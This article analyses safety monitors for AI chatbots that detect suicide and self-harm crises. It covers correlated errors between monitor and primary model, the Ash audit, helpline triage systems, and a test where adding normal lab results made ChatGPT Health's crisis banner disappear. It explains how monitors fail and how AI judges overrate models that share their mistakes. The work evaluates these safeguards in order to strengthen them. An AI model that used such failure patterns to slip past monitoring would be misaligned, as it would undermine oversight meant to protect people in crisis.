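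If the monitor and the primary model run on the same cloud provider, both can fail at once. The provider's content filter can block a message about suicide before either model reads it, and an outage can take both models offline.

Some crises are difficult for nearly every model. Madad tested four chatbots from different companies, and all of them detected fewer masked signs of crisis than explicit ones:

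| Model | Explicit signs detected | Masked signs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 42.5% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18.2% | 5.3% |

This pattern alone would produce little correlation. If half the signs were masked, and Claude's and DeepSeek's errors were independent within the masked and unmasked groups, the correlation between their misses would be about 0.09. The models may still share narrower weaknesses, such as trouble with a particular kind of metaphor. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros tested self-harm probes in models from three companies and found that the probes tended to miss figurative posts, but they did not report how often the probes missed the same ones.

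### Which designs are most independent

The designs below run from the least independent to the most:

| Monitor | What it shares with the primary model |
|---|---|
| A probe inside the primary model | The model itself, including how it processes each message |
| The primary model, prompted a second time to check for crises | The model and all its training |
| A guard model fine-tuned from the same base model | Most of the training text |
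| Another company's model, trained on the primary model's labels | Some public text and the labels |
| Another company's model, trained on different data with clinicians' labels | Some public text |

This ranking is based on what the models have in common. No published study appears to have compared all five designs on the same crises. The last design could also be less independent than it looks if the monitor gets less context than the primary model or shares its provider filter.

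The primary model may understand a message and still reply badly, and a probe could catch those failures. The ranking assumes instead that the model fails because it misunderstands the message. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, on 400 medical cases. Of these, 144 described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide, and the model's replies identified only 65 of the hazards (45%). But a probe that read the model's activations gave a hazardous case a higher score than a harmless one 98% of the time.

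The probe's task may have been too easy. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so the probe could partly have learned to distinguish invented messages from real ones. Suicide risk was only one of 18 categories. Still, the result suggests that a probe does not necessarily miss the same crises as the model it is in.

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct Qwen's replies by changing its activations. The most successful method fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made Qwen miss 4 of the 65 it had correctly detected. An operator would probably do better to use the probe to trigger a banner than to steer the reply.

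Recognising suicidal thoughts and responding well to them are separate tasks for other models too. A warning alone does not reliably make a model's replies safer, but Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues found that a response protocol developed with clinicians consistently did. The protocol told the models how to acknowledge the disclosure, check whether the person was safe and help them find support. Phi-4-mini refused to engage with 21% to 28% of disclosures, depending on the dataset, while most of the other models almost always engaged. A monitor built on a different model might not fail in the same way.

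### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors mostly on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

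Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator who bought a chatbot from one company and a monitor from the other would have had no reason to suspect the two models were so similar.

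The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it can't be used in the formula for end-to-end misses. An operator needs to know how often the monitor and the primary model both fail, because a monitor can miss a crisis in only one way, by not flagging it.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from error consistency, a measure closer to what an operator needs. Error consistency takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong and corrects it for chance, as Cohen's kappa does for raters. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so only agreement above 82% counts as similarity. The paper then refines the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the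 probabilities that models assign to each option.

A study of 130 models found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If the same is true of crises, chatbots and monitors could miss fewer crises as they improve, but a larger share of their remaining misses could be the same ones. The study did not establish why the mistakes become more similar, but the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

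*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) has the most useful figures because it measures how correlated models' errors are on the same questions. Chen tested 15 models from nine companies. The last column below applies the formula to a monitor that misses 15% of crises and a primary model that misses 10%.

| Questions | Models compared | Correlation | End-to-end miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
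| Mixed subjects | Same company | 0.53 | 7.2% |
| Mixed subjects | Different companies | 0.46 | 6.4% |
| Harder questions | Same company | 0.40 | 5.8% |
| Harder questions | Different companies | 0.38 | 5.6% |

With these correlations, buying the monitor from a different company would help only slightly. The end-to-end miss rate would still be about four times the 1.5% expected from independent models. These figures come from subjects such as maths and general knowledge, so the correlations for crises could be much higher or lower.

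Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to predict how often three or more will fail together. In a larger test, all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. An operator who uses a keyword list, a monitor and a primary model should therefore count the crises that all three miss.

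A majority vote can discard a correct answer that only a few models give. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, while at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A crisis system can instead offer help whenever either the monitor or the primary model detects a crisis. It then responds to every crisis that at least one of them catches, but also to the false alarms from both.

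Studies in other fields also find that models' errors overlap considerably. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all three models in a group gave the same wrong answer to about 6% of medical questions on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Research cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* found that combining different models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. An operator should probably expect a positive correlation between the errors of a monitor and a primary model that are both language models, but can't predict its size from these studies.

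Shared errors also make end-to-end misses harder to find. An automated judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own company. In tests by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, all nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

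The evidence on suicide risk is weaker. In the validation of VERA-MH, the automated test of chatbots' responses, Bentley and colleagues measured agreement of 0.87 between two judge models from different companies, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was slightly lower, at 0.81. The two models may have shared some mistakes, which would explain the difference, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

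### The Ash audit

The only large study of a monitor and a primary model in real conversations is the audit of Slingshot AI's Ash. Ash's two safeguards, the primary model and the monitor, are fairly different. Slingshot trained the primary model on de-identified psychotherapy data and then on experts' annotations. The monitor sees only the user's messages. It first uses an embedding classifier, trained on real usage data, to flag possible crises liberally. A slower language model then checks the flags.

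Stamatis and colleagues randomly selected 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model judge assessed each conversation four times, using summaries of the user's background and earlier sessions. If the judge flagged a conversation that the monitor had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed on 97% of the conversations.

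| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's flags required | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, the monitor also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed crises that the monitor missed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Primary model offered crisis help | 42 | 35 | 77 |
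| End-to-end misses | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Of the 276 conversations that the overloaded clinicians reviewed under the September rule, 231 (84%) involved no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Under the stricter December rule, this fell to 33 of 68 (49%). The stricter rule may have excluded some crises that the monitor missed. It would not have excluded the three end-to-end misses from September, since the judge had flagged each at least three times.

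All three end-to-end misses were about self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, the primary model got the user to commit to contacting someone but did not give a helpline. In the third, the primary model calmed the user's urge to self-harm without offering crisis resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. The January 2026 version of the study called these "edge cases" rather than true false negatives, but the later version counts all three as misses.

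Ash's primary model was a good backup for its monitor. It interpreted the private code of symbols and colours that the monitor could not, and it offered crisis help in 77 of the 80 confirmed crises that the monitor missed (96%, 95% interval 89% to 99%). Stamatis and colleagues also report an end-to-end failure rate of 0.38%, which is the 3 remaining failures divided by all 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But 264 of those 800 were false alarms, and clinicians never reviewed the 456 that the monitor had also flagged. The failure rate among the 80 missed crises, 3.8%, is more relevant to a user whose crisis the monitor has missed.

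The audit provides much less evidence about whether the monitor is a good backup for the primary model. To find out, clinicians would have to count the crises in which the primary model offered no help but the monitor displayed a banner. Any such crises would be among the conversations they did not review.

### Why the audit can't show whether the misses are correlated

If the primary model fails in 3.8% of the crises the monitor misses, an operator needs to know whether it fails more or less often in the crises the monitor catches. Neither the study nor its supplement reports this.

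Clinicians found 6 crises in the random sample of 600 conversations. The primary model had offered help in all 6, but the study does not report whether the monitor flagged them. If the same 1% rate held across all 20,000 conversations, there were about 200 crises, with a 95% interval of roughly 75 to 430. The monitor missed at least 80, so its miss rate would be about 40% if there were 200 crises and 19% if there were 430. This estimate is rough because it rests on six cases, but it suggests that the monitor missed many crises and that Ash relied heavily on its primary model.

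If there were 200 crises and the monitor missed 80, it caught 120. The correlation would then depend on how many of those 120 the primary model missed:

| Primary model's misses among the 120 | Its overall miss rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.01 |
| 12 | 7.5% | −0.12 |

The audit is consistent with all three rows. The last row is plausible because when a user mentions past or less urgent suicidal thoughts, Ash's primary model may continue an ordinary therapeutic conversation while the monitor displays a banner. If clinicians counted those replies as misses, the primary model would fail more often in the crises that the monitor catches.

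These correlations are all small, but they may be underestimates because the judge selected nearly all the cases that clinicians saw. If the monitor, the primary model and the judge all missed the risk in a message, clinicians could find it only if it was in the random sample of 600. The judge's instructions also excluded some passive suicidal thoughts, for instance when the user denied any intent and was engaged in therapy. At one point they included a statement that the monitor had not flagged the conversation, which might have made the judge less likely to flag it.

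To allow for crises that the judge missed, Stamatis and colleagues estimated that the 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and 5.5 end-to-end misses. The higher figure assumes that the judge caught 54% of crises, the lower limit from the random sample. It also assumes that the judge finds end-to-end misses as easily as other crises. But two AI systems have already failed to respond to those cases, so the judge, a third AI system, is probably more likely to overlook them than other crises.

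Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research. The authors can't publish the conversations because of users' privacy, so outsiders can't check the labels. Users who agree to share their data may be more open about their problems than others. The results may not apply to a general chatbot, whose primary model lacks Ash's specialised training.

### What would settle the question

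To measure the correlation, researchers need to sort confirmed crises by what each safeguard did. This invented table shows 1,000 crises with the miss rates from the first example and a correlation of 0.5:

| | Primary model offers crisis help | Primary model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises a flag | 819 | 31 | 850 |
| Monitor raises no flag | 81 | 69 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

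If the misses were independent, the monitor and the primary model would both miss 15 crises instead of 69. Only the monitor helps in 31 crises, and only the primary model helps in 81.

Clinicians would have to find the crises without using either safeguard's decisions or a similar model's flags. Researchers would also need to score the primary model's replies with the monitor switched off, for example by having the model answer each disclosure again. Otherwise, a flag could change the reply and make the primary model seem better than it is. Separate tables for direct statements, hints and disclosures that depend on earlier messages would show whether any correlation comes only from the harder cases.

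In this example, researchers would expect about 300 crises to include 4 or 5 end-to-end misses if the two models' misses were independent, and about 21 if the correlation were 0.5, so a sample of that size would be enough to distinguish the two. If 1% of conversations are crises, as in Ash's random sample, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations to find that many.

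Slingshot could take a cheaper first step by having clinicians review the 456 conversations that both the judge and the monitor flagged, only about a third more than the 344 they have already read. The review would fill in the top row of the table for crises that the judge can detect, and show how often the monitor's banner was the only help a user received. Slingshot would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed either model, because an update could make their mistakes more alike.

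## Results from crisis lines and telehealth

Crisis lines and telehealth companies already employ people who read messages and record which ones are crises, so they can check a monitor's flags against those records instead of having clinicians search tens of thousands of conversations. Since at least 2013, some have used software to choose which messages staff read first, while a trained person still writes the reply. Most of these systems are much simpler than today's language models, so their accuracy is mainly of historical interest. Their results are more useful for showing what happens when a flag reaches someone ready to act on it.

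### Cerebral's message monitor

Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe a monitor at Cerebral, a US telehealth company, in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. Cerebral's patients use a chat system to ask their care team about appointments and medication, but some write when they are suicidal. Crisis specialists help these patients once somebody finds the messages. Before the monitor, patients waited more than nine hours on average for a response to a chat message.

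The monitor first checked each message for any of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness", and treated messages with none of them as harmless. It then scored the rest using a regression on weighted counts of words and short phrases. Every ten minutes, software collected the new messages and posted any flags to the specialists' Slack channel. The specialists read each flag and pressed a button to mark it as appropriate or not, which also gave the developers labels for retraining.

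The monitor screened for suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence and non-suicidal self-injury. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" counted as crises. To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and settled on 20. For a well-calibrated model, that implies a threshold of 1/21, or about 0.05, but the team used a lower one, 0.01.

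| | Stored messages | Live use, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient messages | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | About 0.5% |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 12% | 97.0% after the filter, about 99.7% overall |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 66% |

On the stored messages, the monitor did little to separate crises from harmless messages. It flagged about 440 of the 481, and flagging every message would have given a positive predictive value of 33%. The test was unusually hard because the team had found many of the crises by collecting what patients wrote in the week before a recorded crisis, so many of the harmless messages came from people who were close to a crisis and sounded like it. In live use, most harmless messages were short and routine. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the better specificity in live use partly to the lower share of crises,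 but a lower base rate should not change specificity by itself.

The live monitor raised about 780 flags in the month, or 25 a day, few enough for specialists to read carefully. Eight or nine of each day's flags were false. Among patients aged 18 to 21, the monitor caught 98% of about 40 crises, so there was no sign that it did worse with the youngest adults.

The live sensitivity is less certain. The team counted 17 missed crises, 4 of which the filter had stopped because its list lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive". On that count, the whole system caught 516 of 533 crises, or 97%. But the paper also says the filter stopped 28 crises, which would lower sensitivity to 93%. Both figures may be too high, because nobody systematically searched the unflagged messages for crises. The team counted a miss only if other staff noticed the message and passed it to a specialist, as company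 policy required. If the monitor and the staff both overlooked a hint of crisis, the team counted the message as harmless.

After the monitor went live, the daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's decision was between 8 and 13 minutes. The specialists' review took a minute or less, so nearly all the delay came before the flag appeared, probably because the software ran only every ten minutes.

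The improvement over nine hours is clearly large, but its exact size is unknown. The nine-hour figure is an average, which a few very long waits can raise, while the later figure is a median for flagged messages only. The later figure also measures the time until a specialist pressed the button, not until anyone contacted the patient. Patients whose crises the monitor missed still had to wait for staff to notice.

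### Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line is a US service whose volunteer counsellors answer people by text message. Its *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) describes how the service began in 2013 with a list of 50 words. If any of them appeared in a person's first few messages, the conversation moved to the top of the queue. The list flagged even people who wrote that they were depressed but not suicidal.

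By 2017, Crisis Text Line had replaced the word list with a model that learned which words and phrases appeared unusually often in the opening messages of high-risk conversations. The labels came from a survey that counsellors completed after each conversation. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model was 90.2% accurate, with 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and a 13% lower miss rate. Crisis Text Line did not publish the underlying rates. If fewer than 9.8% of the conversations were high-risk, a model that flagged nothing would have been more accurate.

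*Detecting Crisis*, a later Crisis Text Line post, reports that a group of neural networks identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk of suicide in their first conversations. This figure, the service's best known, appears to be sensitivity measured against counsellors' judgements, so the networks would have missed about one in seven of these people.

It is unclear who counted as being at severe imminent risk. In 2017, the service defined imminent risk as suicidal thoughts together with a plan, access to the means and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. But the neural networks were trained on every conversation that counsellors had tagged "Suicide", a much broader group. The labels may also depend partly on the software. The original system highlighted flagged conversations in orange, which may have led counsellors to ask more about suicide and made them more likely to use the tag.

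Crisis Text Line published the 86% figure without the false-positive rate or the size of the test set. The model could have caught 86% of these people by flagging 5% of all conversations or by flagging half of them. In the second case, moving flagged people to the top of the queue would save them little time.

Swaminathan and colleagues cite a fall in the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. A quarter of these texters waited more than 35 minutes before the change and more than 11 minutes afterwards. The paper also cites a Crisis Text Line system with two models, for suicidal risk and ongoing self-harm, that had a sensitivity of 89%.

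More recently, *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) used the service's data to study which suicidal people are in immediate danger. It examined the early parts of conversations for signs that counsellors would need to call emergency services. Conversations that needed such a call were more likely to mention the police, anxiety or depressed mood, and the texter tended to write more than the counsellor. Crisis Text Line (2026) is also helping the Youth AI Safety Institute test AI products against the actual behaviour of young people at risk.

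### Therapy messages and other helplines

In *Just in time crisis response*, Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues describe an alert system for patients who write to a therapist. They first searched transcripts for places where therapists had responded to suicide risk, then had experts rate what the patients had written. This is an efficient way to find rare disclosures, but it could exclude those that the therapist overlooked, so a model trained on the data may learn to detect mainly the kinds of messages therapists already notice.

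Researchers have also tested models on conversations from several helplines. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) used chats from krisenchat, a German service for young people. *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning* (Grimland, Benatov and colleagues, 2024) used chats from Sahar, an Israeli helpline staffed by volunteers, as did *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025). *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) used conversations from SafeUT, a US text line with professional counsellors. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* used calls to Lebanon's national helpline. All these results come from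 stored conversations. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

| Service | Sample | Source of the label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written psychotherapy | 85,216 sentences, from transcripts of 1,864 patients | Experts' ratings | AUC 0.83 |
| krisenchat | 1,348 chats, ages 14 to 25 | Three trained raters using the Columbia scale | AUC 0.89 |
| Sahar, all chats | 17,564 chats, 3,097 of them suicidal | Volunteers' tags | AUC 0.92, sensitivity 78% |
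| Sahar, suicidal chats only | 3,309 chats, 312 with imminent risk | Decision to involve police or child protection | AUC 0.69, sensitivity 49% |
| SafeUT | 5,992 conversations, 15% at higher risk | Counsellors' ratings | AUC 0.90, sensitivity 62% |
| Lebanon's helpline | 297 calls, 30% at high risk | Operators' answers on the Columbia scale | AUC 0.93, sensitivity 89% |

The two Sahar results show that finding suicidal people is much easier than working out which of them are in immediate danger. The krisenchat model had a similar weakness. It recognised essentially all the non-suicidal chats, but only 65% of those with suicidal thoughts and 72% of those with a method, intent or an attempt, mostly because it confused these two groups with each other. Thomas and colleagues had duplicated some of the rarer cases in the test set and excluded chats that ended too early to assess, so the model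 might do worse in real use.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* tested a general language model on 100 krisenchat transcripts. With its randomness set to zero, the model identified only 25% to 42% of moderate-risk cases, depending on the prompt. The Lebanese study had better results with a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, which found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in its test set after the calls were translated into English. An Arabic-centred model found none of the 18 before fine-tuning and 12 afterwards.

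Models that use context seem to catch more than phrase lists do. The Sahar model in the table is a neural network that reads the messages in sequence. *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection* (Grimland, Liberman and colleagues, 2025) used a regression on counts of listed phrases in chats from the same years. The regression caught 48% of suicidal chats and the neural network caught 78%, though their positive predictive values were similar, at 73% and 69%.

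Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. When reviewers reread 32 SafeUT conversations that the model had supposedly missed, they judged 15 to be lower risk, as the model had. Counsellors may also forget to record a risk, because they handle several conversations at once. The reviewers read only cases where the model and counsellor disagreed, so they could not find crises that both had missed.

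### Whether faster answers help patients

No published study appears to have tested whether ranking messages with software reduces suicide attempts, hospital visits or distress. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest studying hospital stays and emergency visits, but they measured only accuracy and speed. Crisis Text Line's published results also concern accuracy and waiting times.

Some evidence suggests that the human help itself works. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025) cites a survey in which two-thirds of suicidal people who used a US crisis chat found it helpful, and nearly half were less suicidal by the end. In another study, 80% of interviewed callers believed that follow-up calls had stopped them from killing themselves. Both findings are self-reported, and people who found the service unhelpful may have been less likely to take part. In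 *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) studied outcomes at a Dutch suicide helpline to find out which counsellor messages mattered most.

If the help works, getting it sooner is probably better. But ranking a queue does not add counsellors, so it shortens some waits by lengthening others. Suppose 100 people are waiting, 10 of them at high risk, and counsellors answer one person a minute. If they answer in order of arrival, the average wait is about 50 minutes. If software moves nine of the high-risk people and nine others to the front, those 18 wait about 10 minutes on average and everyone else waits about an hour. The high-risk person the software missed is likely to wait longer than before.

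In 2020, the US national lifeline responded to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts, according to figures cited by Swaminathan and colleagues. At a service that busy, if a false alarm pushes someone else down the queue, a counsellor could fail to reach that person at all. *When AI Listens First* (2026) uses a queueing model to study when a helpline would benefit from an AI system that both screens callers and offers emotional support. A trial could compare people's distress and later hospital visits under different ways of ordering the queue.

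### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot operators can copy much of how Cerebral ran its monitor. They can ask the people who will handle flags how many false alarms they would accept to catch one crisis, collect a label with every decision, and measure performance on live messages. They can also use more than one level of urgency. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes a system that sorts posts on the support forum ReachOut.com into four levels. Moderators leave posts at the lowest level to the community, give the community a chance to answer those at the next level, and respond to the top two levels as soon as possible.

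The accuracy figures are much harder to apply to a general chatbot like ChatGPT, because people who contact a helpline are far more likely to be in crisis. About 18% of Sahar's chats involved suicidal thoughts, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. Even at Cerebral, the rate of crisis messages was about 0.5%, ten times ChatGPT's. If Cerebral's monitor made errors at the same rates on ChatGPT, only about 16% of its flags would be correct, instead of 66%.

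Helpline staff also ask about suicide directly. Lebanon's operators ask the Columbia questions during the call, so the transcript may contain the answers that determined its label. SafeUT's counsellors are also supposed to ask. A chatbot user may give one hint that nobody follows up, which leaves a monitor with much less evidence. Crisis Text Line's model uses only the opening messages, so it is closer to a chatbot monitor in this respect, but the people texting have already chosen to contact a crisis service.

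A model trained on helpline data can also learn patterns that would be misleading elsewhere. In Sahar's chats, people who mentioned being bullied had about 20% lower odds of being suicidal than others. Bullying probably doesn't protect against suicidal thoughts. People who are bullied have another reason to contact a helpline, while many of the others contact it because they are suicidal. On a general chatbot, most people aren't in crisis, so a mention of bullying could well be a warning sign. If a developer reused the Sahar model there, it might score some users who needed help too low.

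Mistakes also have different consequences in the two settings. At Cerebral, a false alarm took up a minute or less of a specialist's time, and staff still read the messages the monitor did not flag. On a general chatbot, a false alarm can do far more harm if it leads to an alert to a parent, and usually no person reads the unflagged messages, so the developer may never learn of a missed crisis.

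## Results from consumer chatbots

Only the companies that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have both the conversations and the monitors' flags, so nobody else can count the crises the monitors miss. Outsiders can send a chatbot invented messages and see whether a helpline appears, read what the companies publish, or look at the records that families cite in lawsuits. This evidence is much more limited than the results from Cerebral or the audit of Ash, but it concerns products with far more users.

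### The ChatGPT Health banner test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began three days of tests through its ordinary web page. They mainly tested whether the chatbot told people to seek care urgently enough. Clinicians wrote short cases, and the team submitted each one in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient repeated misleading advice from a friend, and whether a problem such as cost or transport made it hard to see a doctor.

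One case was a 27-year-old man who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks, had thought of a method and wanted help. When the message contained only his symptoms and history, a "Help is available" banner linking to the 988 lifeline appeared in all 16 versions. When the team added normal laboratory results, which did not make him any safer, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

The written advice did not change in the same way. With or without the test results, ChatGPT Health always told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable. But its explanations differed. One reply to a message without the results focused on his suicidal thoughts and the method he had mentioned, while one reply to a message with them said that his tests were normal and did not suggest a medical cause for the thoughts.

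Ramaswamy and colleagues then added five more scenarios, ranging from a 41-year-old who wished not to wake up to a 34-year-old who thought about suicide after losing a job. Each scenario had two forms, which made 14 cases and 224 replies in total. The banner appeared for 4 of the 14 cases, but in none of the 160 replies for the other 10.

The banner also seemed to appear less often when the danger was greater. It appeared in 1 of the 6 cases in which the patient was actively suicidal and had identified a method, and in 3 of the other 8. The paper calls this pattern inverted relative to clinical severity, but the numbers are too small to establish that. If the four banners had been spread at random over the 14 cases, the first group would have had one or none about 41% of the time. Still, it is worrying that the banner did not reliably appear when a patient had a method in mind.

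The contrast between 16 and 0 is much more convincing, because the two sets of messages differed only in the laboratory results. However, the 16 versions of a case are nearly the same message, so they are closer to one example than to 16. The test shows that adding normal results can remove the banner, but not how often this happens to real users, who seldom write like a clinician's case notes. OpenAI may also have changed the banner since January.

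### Why the banner may have disappeared

The laboratory results may have diluted the warning sign, because a classifier that scores a whole message could give it a lower score when one alarming sentence appears among many harmless numbers. McKenzie and colleagues saw similar dilution with their probe.

The blood counts may also have made the message look like a case from a textbook. Medical students and doctors paste blood counts into chatbots more often than people in crisis do, so a classifier could have learned to treat such text as professional. That inference would be reasonable for most messages, but it would be dangerous for this patient.

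Another possibility is that the monitor reads the chatbot's reply, either alone or with the user's message. A reply about normal blood tests might then score lower than one about suicidal thoughts, even though both patients disclosed the same thing.

The classifier may have worked correctly in every case. The app could have a rule that hides the banner in some situations, such as when a message contains medical records or the reply already recommends prompt care. A simple limit on how often one account sees the banner is less likely, since the banner appeared all 16 times for the messages without results.

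An outside tester can't tell whether a missing banner comes from a classifier error or a display rule, because the screen looks the same either way. The tester sees only the share of crisis messages that lead to a banner, which is the share the monitor flags multiplied by the share of those flags that the app acts on. In this test it was 4 out of 14, or 29%. The monitor could have flagged 29% of the messages and the app displayed a banner every time, or the monitor could have flagged all of them and the app displayed a banner for 29%. OpenAI would need a better classifier or a lower threshold in the first case, and a different display rule in the second.

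Researchers could narrow down the explanations by replacing the laboratory results with an equally long passage about gardening. If the banner still didn't appear, dilution would be the likely cause. If it reappeared, the medical content must have mattered, but they still wouldn't know whether it had lowered the classifier's score or triggered a rule. OpenAI could settle the question by looking up the scores.

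Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the safeguard is "not calibrated to clinical risk". That describes the banner fairly, whatever the reason. Someone who has seen the banner once may expect it whenever it is needed and feel reassured when it doesn't appear.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

In August 2025, OpenAI described classifiers that check ChatGPT's replies and automatically block those that go against the model's safety training. Protections are stronger for minors and for people who are not logged in. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds because the classifiers had sometimes underestimated severity.

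A lower threshold would help with replies that the classifier scored slightly too low. It would not be a workable fix for replies scored near zero, because a threshold low enough to catch them would block almost everything. To fix those errors, developers have to retrain the classifier or give it more context. OpenAI did not disclose how many missed replies were of each kind.

Anthropic's *Protocol for Addressing Expressions of Suicidal Ideation, Suicide, and Self-Harm Risk* describes a monitor that screens for suicidal thoughts, fiction about suicide, and requests for advice on helping someone else in distress. Showing a banner in response to these requests for advice is sensible, since a worried friend may also need a helpline. The protocol describes this monitoring only for Anthropic's own consumer app, so a company that builds a chatbot on Claude can't assume that its users will see the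 banner.

The helplines in Claude.ai's banner come from ThroughLine, which maintains a list of services in more than 170 countries, according to Anthropic. The protocol also mentions internal procedures for concerns that reach Anthropic in other ways, such as a report from another user. Anthropic may therefore still learn of some people the monitor misses, but only if somebody else notices them.

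Anthropic states in its protocol that it regularly evaluates its detection systems, but the figures in the company post it cites for details measure Claude's replies, not the classifier. In one test, Claude models continued real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles that older models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.1.

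Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's protocol gives a monitor's sensitivity, its false-positive rate or the share of its flags that are correct. They also don't report how often a flag leads to a banner, how many messages pass before the first flag, or whether the monitor does worse with teenagers, indirect disclosures or languages other than English. Outsiders know far more about the monitor in Ash, a much smaller product. An overall miss rate would reveal very little about how to evade a monitor, though a company might worry that publishing more detail would help people do so.

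The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* states that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company's Moderation API, a content-filtering service, is up to 99.8% accurate on self-harm. Even if that figure is right, crises are so rare on ChatGPT that a filter that never flagged anything would be more accurate.

Google's public comments are less specific. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Study* (2026), Google senior director Megan Jones Bell said that "Gemini continues to improve" and that the company applies its long experience with crisis support to its AI tools. The statement includes no figures on detection.

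### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

A system fails to detect a crisis if no part of it recognises the danger. It fails to act if some part recognises the danger but the user doesn't get adequate help. The difference matters because a better classifier can't fix a failure to act:

| What goes wrong | What the user sees | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor scores the message too low | No banner | Better training data, more context or a lower threshold |
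| The monitor flags the message, but a rule hides the banner | No banner | A different display rule |
| The banner appears, but the reply is harmful | A helpline beside dangerous text | Stopping or replacing the reply |
| The primary model recognises the crisis but leaves out a needed step | A kind but incomplete reply | Training or instructions for the primary model |
| The monitor flags the same user repeatedly | The same helpline each time | A stronger response to repeated flags |

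Failures to act are especially serious when the user has told nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her mother spoke publicly about this after Sophie's death.

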